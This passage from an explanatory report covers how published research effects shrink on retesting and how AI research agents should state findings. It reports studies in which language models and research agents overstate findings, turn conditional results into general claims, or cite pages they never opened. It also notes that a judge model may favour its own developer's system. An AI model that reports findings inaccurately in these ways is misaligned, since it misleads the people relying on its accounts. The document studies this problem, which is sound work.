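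PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that starts the small matrices at different values. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on math problems, averaged over three runs. Batch size is the number of examples the model processes at each training step.

| Batch size | LoRA, shared rate | PiSSA, shared rate | Gain | LoRA, tuned | PiSSA, tuned | Gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
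| 16 | 20.00 | 19.09 | −0.91 | 20.00 | 20.61 | 0.61 |
| 64 | 17.54 | 20.68 | 3.14 | 20.46 | 20.68 | 0.22 |
| 128 | 15.92 | 19.61 | 3.69 | 20.32 | 20.65 | 0.33 |

Take the middle row. At a shared learning rate of 0.0002, PiSSA leads by 3.14 points. The standard deviations across runs are 0.77 for PiSSA and 0.29 for LoRA, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77^2 + 0.29^2}{3}} \approx 0.47$$

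The gain is more than six standard errors from zero, so a paper could truthfully call it significant. But the shared learning rate of 0.0002 is the best one for PiSSA, while LoRA does best at about three times that rate. With each method at its own best rate, the gain falls to 0.22 points, a retained share of 0.07. Its standard error is about 0.64, so it is indistinguishable from zero. Running more seeds at the shared rate would only have measured the unfair comparison more precisely, without exposing the problem. With a batch size of 16, PiSSA looks worse than LoRA at the same shared rate.

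PiSSA needs a lower learning rate than LoRA, largely because its starting values put the model where the error changes more sharply. If the engineer's company now runs LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0002, switching to PiSSA would add about 3 points, but raising LoRA's learning rate would add 2.9.

Lee and colleagues found that the methods' best scores were within 1% to 2% of each other across the models and tasks they tested. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also found that plain LoRA with suitable settings scored highest on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, and tied for first on a programming test. A better variant may still exist. Lee and colleagues tested only models with up to 13 billion parameters, and they mention one variant, LoRA-One, whose developers reported an advantage of about 2% even after a thorough search of learning rates.

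Reported gains from new optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, have also shrunk on retesting. Several papers claim that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double training speed on a small model. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a properly tuned AdamW, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters, which reduces the training needed by about 9%.

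The last part of that decline, from small models to larger ones, is transfer loss, which would remain even with perfect baselines. Retests can also disagree. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Muon beat another called Mars, while Semenov and colleagues found the reverse, probably in part because they used much smaller batches.

### Prompting techniques and newer models

Prompting techniques change only the instructions, so they are easy to retest. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tested five published effects on six models, using 750 questions they had checked by hand. Adding "Let's think step by step" had improved accuracy by about 36% in the original study, but it made no difference on average in the retest. Telling the model to act as an expert added about 1%. Asking it to read the question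 twice helped only the two Llama 3 models.

Vaugrante and colleagues explained one of the failures using the original paper's results. The paper claimed that emotional appeals such as "This is very important to my career" improved performance by 115%, but that figure was for the best of 11 appeals. The average across all 11 was 4.4% on the same benchmark. An agent could have found this selection inflation without any replication by reading past the abstract.

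The null results for single models are weaker evidence. Each combination of model and benchmark had only 150 questions, so even a gain of 8.7 points wasn't significant. The pooled results across all models and questions could rule out an average gain of more than about 2 points, but not a useful gain for one model.

Step-by-step prompting, or chain-of-thought, is a good test of whether an effect has really changed, because newer models often reason in writing without being told to. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K. The step-by-step instruction raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, from 67.3% to 81.4%, but raised that of Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, only from 83.8% to 86.1%. An older form of the technique, which shows the model worked examples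 first, lowered Mathstral's score to 74.2% at best.

Researchers still use those worked examples as a standard baseline. If a new method raised Mathstral's score to 85%, its developers could report a gain of nearly 11 points over that baseline, even though the model scores within about 1 point of 85% when given only the question.

The measured gain also depends on what counts as answering without reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in the baseline condition. They therefore tested 36 models with two baselines. In the requested baseline, they told the model to give only its final answer. In the forced baseline, they wrote the start of the model's answer and stopped its output after a few words.

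The most accurate model, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points on competition mathematics against the requested baseline and 16.0 against the forced one. It had ignored the instruction and written a long answer to 79% of the questions. Ariel and colleagues could predict the smaller gain from the larger one by assuming that only the short answers left room for improvement:

$$16.0 \times (1 - 0.79) \approx 3.4$$

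Written reasoning therefore still helps this model, but the baseline now includes most of the benefit. An agent that found the 2.7 figure would be wrong to tell the engineer that reasoning no longer helps. The engineer needs that figure if the company's software lets the model write freely, and the 16.0 figure if the software cuts replies short. The correction failed on a benchmark where many long answers were just long names.

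Changing the baseline also reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs of models. On GSM8K, it changed the average effect of showing a model five solved questions from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 2.9.

### Studies built on commercial models

Many results depend on models that only their owner can run or update. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. They tried to reproduce the 18 that used OpenAI models and seemed to supply usable code and data, but only five were complete enough to run. After repeating each experiment up to 30 times, they reproduced none of the five fully and only two partly.

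The largest drop was in a study of translating code between programming languages. The original reported 79.9% success for programs written in Python, but the best of 15 new runs reached only 56%. The paper didn't include the version of GPT-4 used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. Their choice, a difference in the software or an error in the original could each explain the gap, so an agent can report that the result failed to reproduce but not why.

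Baseline drift is clearer in a second study, which had proposed adding extra information about a program to the prompt when asking a model to summarise code. In the rerun, possibly on a newer version of GPT-3.5, the plain prompt scored higher than originally published for both Java and Python. The extra information still helped slightly with Java but now made the summaries worse for Python and PHP.

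Some results varied too much between runs for a single number to be informative. In a study of detecting security flaws, one configuration's precision (the share of its warnings that were correct) ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs of the same experiment. The published figure of 75.2% fell within that range, so it counted as reproducible, but another engineer could easily have got 60%.

### What an agent should extract instead of the date

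Age is a much poorer guide to how much an effect has shrunk here than it is for stock returns, and a fixed discount per year would be wrong in all of these cases. The 2006 metric-learning method held up better than many of its successors, and plain LoRA matches variants that came years later. The code-summarisation gain had reversed for two languages within about two years. The prompt "Let's think step by step" dates from 2022, yet it adds 14 points to one 2024 model and 2 to another.

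The agent should look for four facts:

- **Model generation.** Which models and exact versions did the authors test, and do those models already do what the technique asks for? A gain on a model that doesn't reason unprompted says little about one that does.
- **Baseline.** Did the authors run the baseline themselves or copy its score from an earlier paper? Did they tune it as thoroughly as their own method, including the learning rate?
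- **Number of runs.** Is the score an average or the best run, and how much do runs vary? A 3-point gain from one run means little if seeds differ by 5 points.
- **Test-set date.** Did the test questions appear online before the model's training data ended? Did the authors choose their settings on separate data?

Many papers leave out some of these facts. Of the 18 studies that Angermeir and colleagues tried to run, ten didn't specify the exact model version in their code and data. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that 38% of 24 AI research systems had released the seeds or logs needed to repeat a run. When a fact is missing, the agent should say so, because a reader may otherwise assume the researchers tuned the baseline and averaged several runs.

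An agent could also rerun the experiment, but its failures would be hard to interpret. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 recent papers and enough computing time to reproduce one central result from each. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers whose authors had released everything, and on 27% where it had to train the model itself. Where agents also had to write the code, the best rate was 15%. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget, and a common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. Three of the four agents used open-weight models, so stronger systems may do better. But such a failure mainly shows that the agent had trouble, so it shouldn't trigger a decay flag.

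Before the company adopts the new method, the engineer can run an easier check by trying several learning rates for the current method and choosing among them on data kept separate from the test set. If this recovers most of the 3 points, the company may not need the new method.

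## From laboratory evidence to the user's setting

Unlike the engineer, the manager usually has to start from a study of other people in another place. Even if that study was large and fully reported, the reminders may work less well in the manager's offices because of transfer loss.

### What changes outside a study

In a laboratory experiment, researchers control who takes part, what they see and what they can do next. A field trial takes place where people live or work, but researchers may still recruit volunteers, train the staff and check that everyone receives the treatment. In ordinary use, a treatment sent by text doesn't reach everyone, because some messages go to old phone numbers and some employees delete theirs unread.

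Volunteers may also respond differently from other people. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 91 studies of attempts to make people's behaviour greener without paying them. Before any correction for publication bias, the average effect (*d*) was 0.28 among people who had chosen to take part and 0.04 among people who hadn't. Correction brought both close to zero (0.05 and 0.001), so selective publication, rather than a difference between the participants, may explain much of the gap.

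The effect can also depend on who delivers the treatment. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a letter about paying tax that worked better when a tax officer handed it over than when it came by post. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) gives an example from surgery. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation on the main artery in the neck, and only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that hadn't taken part.

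A study may also measure something other than what the user cares about. Szaszi and colleagues cite a trial of financial education in India that improved people's awareness and attitudes but not their longer-term saving or borrowing. Effects can fade as well. In *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?*, Mehic (2026) found that environmental nudges had significant effects up to 60 days afterwards, with more variable results after that. If the reminder study counted bookings within a week, it may be weak evidence of how many people will attend, or of whether the effect will last until next year.

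Finally, large organisations often can't use the version of an intervention that researchers tested, and the places that agree to host a trial may be unusual. Research on nudges offers evidence on both problems.

### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge, such as a reminder, changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or much changing the financial incentives. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares nudges from academic journals with those tested by two US government teams, one working with federal agencies and the other mainly with cities. The teams had kept records of every trial, including the disappointing ones. From both sources, the paper includes only randomised field trials with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got vaccinated, and excludes payments and changes to the default option.

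| | Academic journals | Government teams |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
| Participants | 505,337 | 23.6 million |
| Median participants per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average uptake without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average increase, percentage points | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Median increase, percentage points | 4.1 | 0.5 |

The government average is 0.16 of the journal average. This isn't a retained share in the strict sense, because the government teams weren't repeating the journal studies. It also isn't a measure of transfer loss. DellaVigna and Linos looked at the most significant result in each journal paper and found nine papers with a t-statistic in the range just above the usual threshold but only two in the equally wide range just below it. Their model estimates that trials with no significant result were about a tenth as likely to appear in print.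 Without that filter, the journal average would have been 3.9 points, so publication bias accounts for about two-thirds of the gap:

$$\frac{8.7-3.9}{8.7-1.4} \approx 0.66$$

When they added the nudges' characteristics to the model, publication bias explained 77% of the gap and the characteristics about 20%. In summary, they put publication bias's share at about 70%. An agent that attributed the whole gap to the move from academia to government would therefore be mostly wrong. Even the remaining difference, between 3.9 and 1.4 points, could be due to chance, because the 3.9-point estimate has a standard error of 1.9.

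The characteristics matter because the journal and government trials tested different kinds of nudges. About 28% of the journal nudges involved talking to people in person, compared with under 1% of the government nudges, and these in-person journal nudges raised uptake by 14.8 points on average. The government teams also said they had to compromise more on their designs. Academic involvement made little difference, since government trials with an academic partner averaged only 1.0 point. Small samples alone don't inflate the average either. When a simulation gave the government trials the journals' small samples, the average stayed at 1.4 points. It rose to 3.4 when the simulation also filtered out most of the non-significant trials.

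Some types of nudge did about as well in government trials as in journal trials. Physical letters raised uptake by 2.4 points in government trials and 1.7 in journal trials, and redesigned choices raised it by 7.0 and 8.9 points, respectively. The comparison for letters includes only four journal trials, and neither group includes laboratory experiments, so these results don't show that field effects can match laboratory ones. But they are a reason not to multiply every published nudge effect by 0.16.

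The size of the loss also depends on how an agent measures it. Proportionally, the journal nudges raised average uptake by 33.4% and the government ones by 8.0%, a ratio of 0.24. In log odds, the average increases are 0.50 and 0.27, a ratio of 0.54. Log odds give more weight to gains from a low starting point than percentage points do. A rise from 1% to 2% is only one percentage point but doubles uptake. The manager needs percentage points, and an agent should say which measure it is using.

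The journal average of 8.7 points was itself too high. In *Meaningless Means #2*, a 2022 post on the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson traced the three largest journal effects to one study of organic bananas in a Swedish supermarket. Telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than others seemed to raise the organic share from 25% to 76%, but the 25% came from the previous week's sales, not a randomly chosen control group. Leaving out that paper lowers the journal average to 6.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos then rechecked the largest half of the effects and found only one more study that perhaps should be excluded. They accepted 6.4 as the revised average, which is still more than four times the government figure. Their estimate of the share due to publication bias was based on the original 8.7, so an agent shouldn't apply it to the revised average.

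### The dispute over the average nudge

A much larger meta-analysis by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues appeared in the same month as the government comparison. It combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average *d* of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with RoBMA, which averages several corrections, and got 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

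Their title is easy to misread. The overall data were about equally likely with or without an average effect, so they didn't show that the average was zero. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11 and the data were about three times as likely with an effect as without one. The evidence for a zero average was stronger for nudges that give people information and for those that assist them with decisions, such as reminders. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change how options are arranged.

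Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages from −0.01 to 0.08. They emphasized the variation between studies more than the averages. If publication bias was severe, 95% of the true effects would lie between about −0.92 and 1.08, so the manager could infer very little about one reminder campaign from the average.

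Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero averages come from the models' assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the estimates in the Mertens data are positive, so a curve centred near zero implies that many harmful nudges went unpublished. The data would look much the same if harmful nudges were rare, most nudges did very little and a few worked well. Using only the positive half of each fitted curve, the post calculates average effects of 0.26 and 0.44. But the manager can't know in advance that the reminders belong to the positive half, so neither figure is a fair forecast.

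The government trials can help here because no results are missing. Their effects are lopsided, as Replication Index suggests. A quarter of the estimates were below 0.06 points, half were below 0.5 and a quarter were above 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos found that a single bell curve fitted the effects poorly and two fitted much better, one centred on 0.35 points with 78% of the trials and the other centred on 5.1 points with the rest. Nudges that clearly backfire therefore seem uncommon, as do nudges with large effects. The average effect of 1.4 points falls between the two groups and describes neither well.

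Corrected averages for related programmes are also small. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses, which covered payments as well as nudges. Correction reduced the average effect from 0.17 to 0.06. The corrected average still depends on which models are used. For the climate studies, Hardaker and colleagues got exactly zero with the full set of models. Without the models that extrapolate from small studies to large ones, they got 0.06 and couldn't say whether there was an effect.

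### Early sites can be unusually good

A programme can lose some of its effect as it spreads, even if researchers publish every trial. Opower's home energy reports are letters that give households energy-saving tips and compare their energy use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, 111 randomised trials of the reports had covered 8.6 million US households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials to predict the results of the other 101.

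Such a prediction adjusts for measured differences between households, such as how much energy they use. It then relies on this assumption:

$$D_i \perp \left(Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\right) \mid X_i$$

*D* records whether household *i* was in one of the early sites, and *X* stands for its measured characteristics. *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are its energy use with and without the reports, so the difference between them is the effect. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, the reports should have the same average effect on households with the same measured characteristics, whether or not they were in an early site.

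The assumption failed even though the first ten sites were spread across the country and included 508,000 households. The predicted savings were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high, a large error for a programme that the media credited with saving about 2%.

Allcott found several reasons. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas adopted the reports earlier, and their customers responded more. Many utilities started with the households that used the most energy, which had more to cut. For-profit utilities tended to join late and got smaller savings. These were sensible decisions, and each trial correctly measured the effect on its own households. The academic experiment that first suggested the idea was even more unusual. Researchers hand-delivered messages to about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, and the effect was three to six times as large as in the first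 ten Opower trials.

An agent therefore can't assume that an eleventh site will see the same effect as ten successful replications, and it should ask how those ten sites came to take part. But it shouldn't discard distant trials in favour of weaker local evidence. For the energy reports, randomised trials elsewhere predicted a site's result better than non-experimental estimates from the site itself.

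### What agents report and what models predict

An agent can pass on all of this only if it records where each study took place, who took part and what the researchers measured. Medical reviewers call evidence "indirect" when these differ from the reader's situation. The tests of agents described earlier don't directly measure whether an agent detects such differences. A system could get a perfect score on MetaSyn, for example, without detecting that every study took place in a university laboratory. An audit would have to identify each cited study's participants, setting and outcome, then check whether the answer marked indirect evidence as such.

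Copying from expert reviews won't always help. Szaszi and colleagues state in the accepted manuscript of their 2025 review that the government trials had an 8% effect, which fell to 6.4% once an invalid paper was excluded. But 6.4 percentage points is the revised average for the journal studies, and the invalid paper was the one about bananas. An agent that repeated the sentence would give the manager a figure more than four times the actual government average and present it as evidence from ordinary use.

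Some researchers ask language models to predict how people will behave instead of looking up how people have behaved. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, tested this with a survey experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some also saw an AI-generated label indicating each headline's accuracy. For every rating, the researchers gave three models the headline, any label and a short description of the participant, and asked for a score from 0 to 10.

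The labels changed the ratings in all three models, but the size of the effect varied. Labels explained about 0.3% of the variation in ratings among people, 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Gemma 2 and 16.8% for Llama 3.2, a very small model. GPT-5.2 also produced a gap close to the human one between headlines that favoured the participant's political side and those that favoured the other side, while Llama showed no gap. Earlier studies that Hoq and Weninger cite found that GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects in psychology, often at a larger size than in people. It also produced significant effects where the original studies had found none.

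These results come from ratings on a screen, so they don't measure how well models predict what people do at work or at home, which human forecasts suggest could be harder. DellaVigna and Linos asked academics and people who run nudge trials to guess the results of their study. The median academic expected 7.0 points for the journal studies, fairly close to the 8.7 in the data, but 4.0 for the government trials, nearly three times the true figure. The median practitioner guessed 1.95 for the government trials. Language models learn from much of the same published literature as the academics, so they may overestimate effects in the same way, though none of these studies tested that.

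Predicting a result is also a different task from reviewing the evidence. A model can guess correctly without having read any study, and it can miss a surprising result that a good review would report. An agent could use predictions to decide which differences between settings to investigate, but it should label any predicted number in its answer as a prediction.

### Matching a study to the manager's offices

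Suppose that in the published trial, clinic patients who had agreed to receive texts got three messages, and bookings for a health check rose from 20% to 28%. The manager has 3,000 staff, 40% of whom already attend the check after an email from the company. The agent could work through five steps.

1. Put the two settings side by side, and write "not reported" where the paper leaves something out.

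| | Published trial | Manager's offices | Likely change in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Patients who agreed to texts | All staff | Smaller |
| Message | Three texts | One text | Probably smaller |
| Comparison | No reminder | Existing email | Smaller |
| Outcome | Booking | Attending | Smaller |
| Access | A clinic, in their own time | On site, in working hours | Unclear |

2. Look for evidence on the differences that could matter most. For example, Szaszi and colleagues cite two very large studies of text reminders for vaccination, in which uptake varied considerably with the number and timing of the messages. The agent should therefore ask whether the manager could send more than one.

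3. Find trials from ordinary use, preferably a set that includes every result. In the government trials, reminders and planning prompts raised uptake by 2.5 points on average, and nudges about health by 0.7. Neither group matches the manager's case exactly, since most of these messages went from public agencies to citizens and few of them were texts.

4. Avoid correcting twice. The government averages have no publication filter to undo, so the agent shouldn't shrink them as it would a single published estimate. It also shouldn't multiply the trial's 8 points by 0.16 after shrinking them, because most of that ratio reflects publication bias.

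5. Convert the result into people. At 8 points, the manager would expect 240 more staff to attend. The two government averages imply about 75 and 20. The agent can give these as a rough range, with the reasons why the offices might do better or worse.

If the decision is expensive, the manager could test the reminders by sending them to a random half of the staff. With 1,500 people in each group and attendance around 40%, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points. That is precise enough to tell whether the reminders achieve anything like the published 8 points, but distinguishing a gain of 2 points from no gain would take a much larger trial than this company could run.

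## Stating an effect no more strongly than the evidence allows

Suppose the agent has found the right studies on text-message reminders, reduced the published estimate and compared the trial with the manager's offices. It still has to put the result into a sentence, and the sentence can go wrong in three ways:

| Error | The agent writes | The evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Too large a number | "Reminders would probably raise attendance at your offices by 8 points." | A gain of perhaps 1 to 3 points |
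| Too much certainty | "Reminders will raise attendance at your offices by 1 to 3 points." | "Will probably" or "may" |
| Too wide a scope | "Reminders get people to attend health checks." | More bookings among clinic patients who had agreed to receive texts |

An answer can overstate an effect's size, certainty or scope without overstating the other two. For example, it can say "probably" and still give a number three times too large. Decay affects the size, but most audits of how AI systems word research findings have looked at certainty and scope.

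### Summaries of a single paper

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked whether 4,900 summaries written by ten language models made broader claims than the 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles they summarized. A summary could broaden a claim by turning a result about the people studied into a "generic", an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Changing the past tense to the present or turning a finding into a recommendation also counted. In one trial, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, leaving out the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

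Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. Among the summaries of those 100 abstracts, 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of Llama 3.3's. For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by three of the models with summaries of the same papers that medical experts had written for the digest NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is an overstatement because this odds ratio is larger than the corresponding ratio of probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the experts' share.

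When the prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled (an odds ratio of 1.90, with a 95% interval from 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek went from 46 broad summaries of the medical abstracts to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and fell from 31 to 24. Nobody has established why the request had this effect. Reducing the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

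All ten models are from early 2025 or before, so the exact rates are out of date. Peters and Chin-Yee also judged the summaries against the original texts without checking whether the texts' own claims were justified, so a summary that repeated a researcher's exaggeration counted as accurate.

It is also unclear whether a change of tense misleads anyone. According to its 2025 abstract, *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* found that readers thought generic and past-tense headlines applied equally widely. A follow-up to the summary study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), found a difference. It showed 432 people 18 research conclusions, each worded as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. People and models together rated the past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than the generics on a five-point scale of how widely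 a conclusion applied.

The follow-up also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Psychologists read generics more narrowly than laypeople did, by 0.32 points, and biomedical researchers did so by 0.48. The models' ratings were broader than laypeople's, by 0.25 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.53 for DeepSeek. A researcher who writes "reminders increase uptake" may therefore mean only that they did so in the trial, while the agent passes it on as a general rule and the manager takes it as one.

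Peters and colleagues then asked how best to report a significant result with a medium-sized effect. Most people (64%) chose "this study suggests", and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses, while DeepSeek's choices mostly matched the people's. Many participants disliked "might" because it was so uninformative. One objected that a claim with "might" "doesn't need any study at all". For an agent, "one trial found" is therefore often a better hedge than "might", since it also shows the manager how much evidence there is. Cautious wording had little effect on credibility, with past-tense claims rated 0.05 points higher than generics and hedged claims 0.14 points lower.

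### Abstracts that already overstate

The abstracts that agents fall back on tend to state results more strongly than the full papers do. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly papers from eight journals, all published by MDPI, stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The discussion made the weakest claim in six of the journals, and only the humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections. A single model did all the rating, but a model's judgment of a claim's strength is what matters for an agent.

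Abstracts in the manager's and the engineer's fields also have problems. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* reports possible or probable spin (wording that makes results look better than they are) in 296 of 663 abstracts (45%). In machine learning, *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 23% less common in abstracts after language models came into wide use, while words such as "outperform" and "prove" stayed as common. Even an agent that reproduces such an abstract accurately will sound too certain.

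### How SmoothScore works

A literature-review agent draws conclusions from many papers at once, so checking it against one paper at a time isn't enough. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied what they call smoothing, in which an agent turns mixed or conditional evidence into a conclusion more decisive than its sources allow. Their method, SmoothScore, has five steps:

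1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight. It has to keep the report's own words, including every hedge and condition, so that the test doesn't penalise a report for a claim it never made.
2. For each conclusion, one model searches every cited document for supporting evidence and another, the skeptic, searches for evidence that contradicts or limits it. Both copy exact quotations and rate their strength. The skeptic labels limitations that the conclusion already admits, so that they don't count against it.
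3. A model lists the issues on which the evidence bears and merges duplicates. For the reminders, these might be bookings, attendance and effects in workplaces.
4. A model files each quotation under one issue, whichever side it supports. A trial that found higher attendance then sits next to one that found no change.
5. A judge, GPT-5, looks for the smallest revision that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence, and this determines the score.

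| Score | Revision needed |
|---:|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change something important, such as the scope, the comparison or the confidence |
| 4 | Narrow the whole conclusion substantially, or present it as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The judge is told to ignore how many quotations each side has, since ten of them may repeat one finding. A conclusion's wording also determines how much contrary evidence is needed to refute it. One failed trial refutes "reminders always work", but a few failed trials don't refute "reminders can work".

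### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues ran seven systems on 125 questions from four collections. Most of the questions were about AI and computer science, so they are closer to the engineer's problem than the manager's. The table gives the results for the largest collection, 65 questions about AI research. Claims that score 3 or more count as materially overstated, and those that score 4 or more count as severely overstated.

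| System | Average score | Materially overstated | Severely overstated | Cited links opened |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 51% | 4% | 1% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% | under 1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% | unknown |

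QUEST and DR Tulu are open-source research agents. Results were similar in the other collections, where 23% to 32% of Luna's claims and 85% to 92% of Gemini's were materially overstated. Within each system, reports with many citations scored about the same as reports with few. So Gemini's score probably isn't explained by its citing far more documents than Luna (about 39 per report against 9), even though more citations give the skeptic more chances to find overstatements.

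Most systems rarely opened the pages they cited. Luna worked mainly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, and it opened no cited page for 45 of its 65 reports. The figures for the two Claude models are harder to interpret because their search tool returns page content in encrypted form. The researchers could count full-page downloads but not how much text the models received from the search itself. QUEST opened the most pages, but a separate model reads each page for it and returns only the parts relevant to a stated goal. If the goal is to find evidence that a method works, QUEST may never see the paragraph about where the method failed.

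Agents repeatedly overstate claims in three ways. They combine separate findings into a conclusion that nobody has tested, as if one trial of text messages and another of letters proved that sending both works best. They leave out the conditions under which a result held. And they use final-sounding phrases such as "definitively proves". Asking an agent which of two approaches is more promising seems to encourage overstatement, because the agent has to pick a side and then omits the evidence against it.

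Two of the paper's authors checked the scoring by rating 73 claims themselves, without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score to 58% of the claims and were within one point on 96%. GPT-5 agreed with one of them, the reference rater, about as often (56% exactly and 93% within one point). But the reference rater gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 had scored that high, so over a third of the claims GPT-5 flagged were debatable.

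The ranking of systems is more reliable than the percentages. Of the three systems in this check, the reference rater and three judge models all ranked Luna first, DR Tulu second and Gemini third. However, Luna's average score on the same claims, where lower is better, was 1.71 with GPT-5 as the judge, 1.96 with the reference rater and 2.88 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 scored Luna, another OpenAI model, better than the reference rater did, and scored the other two systems worse. The gap between Luna and Gemini was 1.33 points with GPT-5 but only 0.75 with the rater, so the table may exaggerate the lead of the two OpenAI systems.

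SmoothScore also has two limitations that matter for decay. The judge treats the cited documents as all the evidence, so an answer that misses a large replication can still get a perfect score, as it can with Chauhan's retraction-aware score. The scale has no penalty for understatement, so an agent could improve its score by hedging everything.

### Instructions and full documents

Singha Roy and colleagues also tested two remedies on Luna and Sonnet 5, using 61 of the questions about AI research. In the first, they instructed the models to state the conditions under which a result was shown, say where sources disagree, avoid combining findings into a stronger claim, avoid conclusive language unless the sources justify it, and say when the sources don't support a conclusion. In the second, they turned off web search and put the full text of every document from the original report into the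 prompt.

| Materially overstated claims | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

Together the remedies removed more than half of the materially overstated claims. This was more than the sum of their separate gains, which would have left Luna at about 20% and Sonnet 5 at 34%. A likely reason is that an agent that has seen only a snippet can't state a study's conditions, and an agent with the whole paper may still leave them out unless asked.

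One of Luna's original claims was that an AI system that keeps learning should protect old knowledge with soft constraints rather than by freezing parts of the model. The claim scored 4 because Luna's own sources included successful uses of freezing. With both remedies, Luna listed freezing as one of several workable options, and the claim scored 1. The new reports were about 40% longer than the originals for Luna and 30% longer for Sonnet 5, and they contained slightly fewer main conclusions.

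These instructions worked, whereas the earlier request to avoid inaccuracies had backfired. They were much more specific, but they were also tested on newer models, and nobody has compared the two prompts on the same system. They also describe almost exactly what the judge rewards, so part of the improvement may be a better match to the scoring. The agents received the documents the first report had cited, so the experiment couldn't show whether either remedy helps an agent find a study it has missed.

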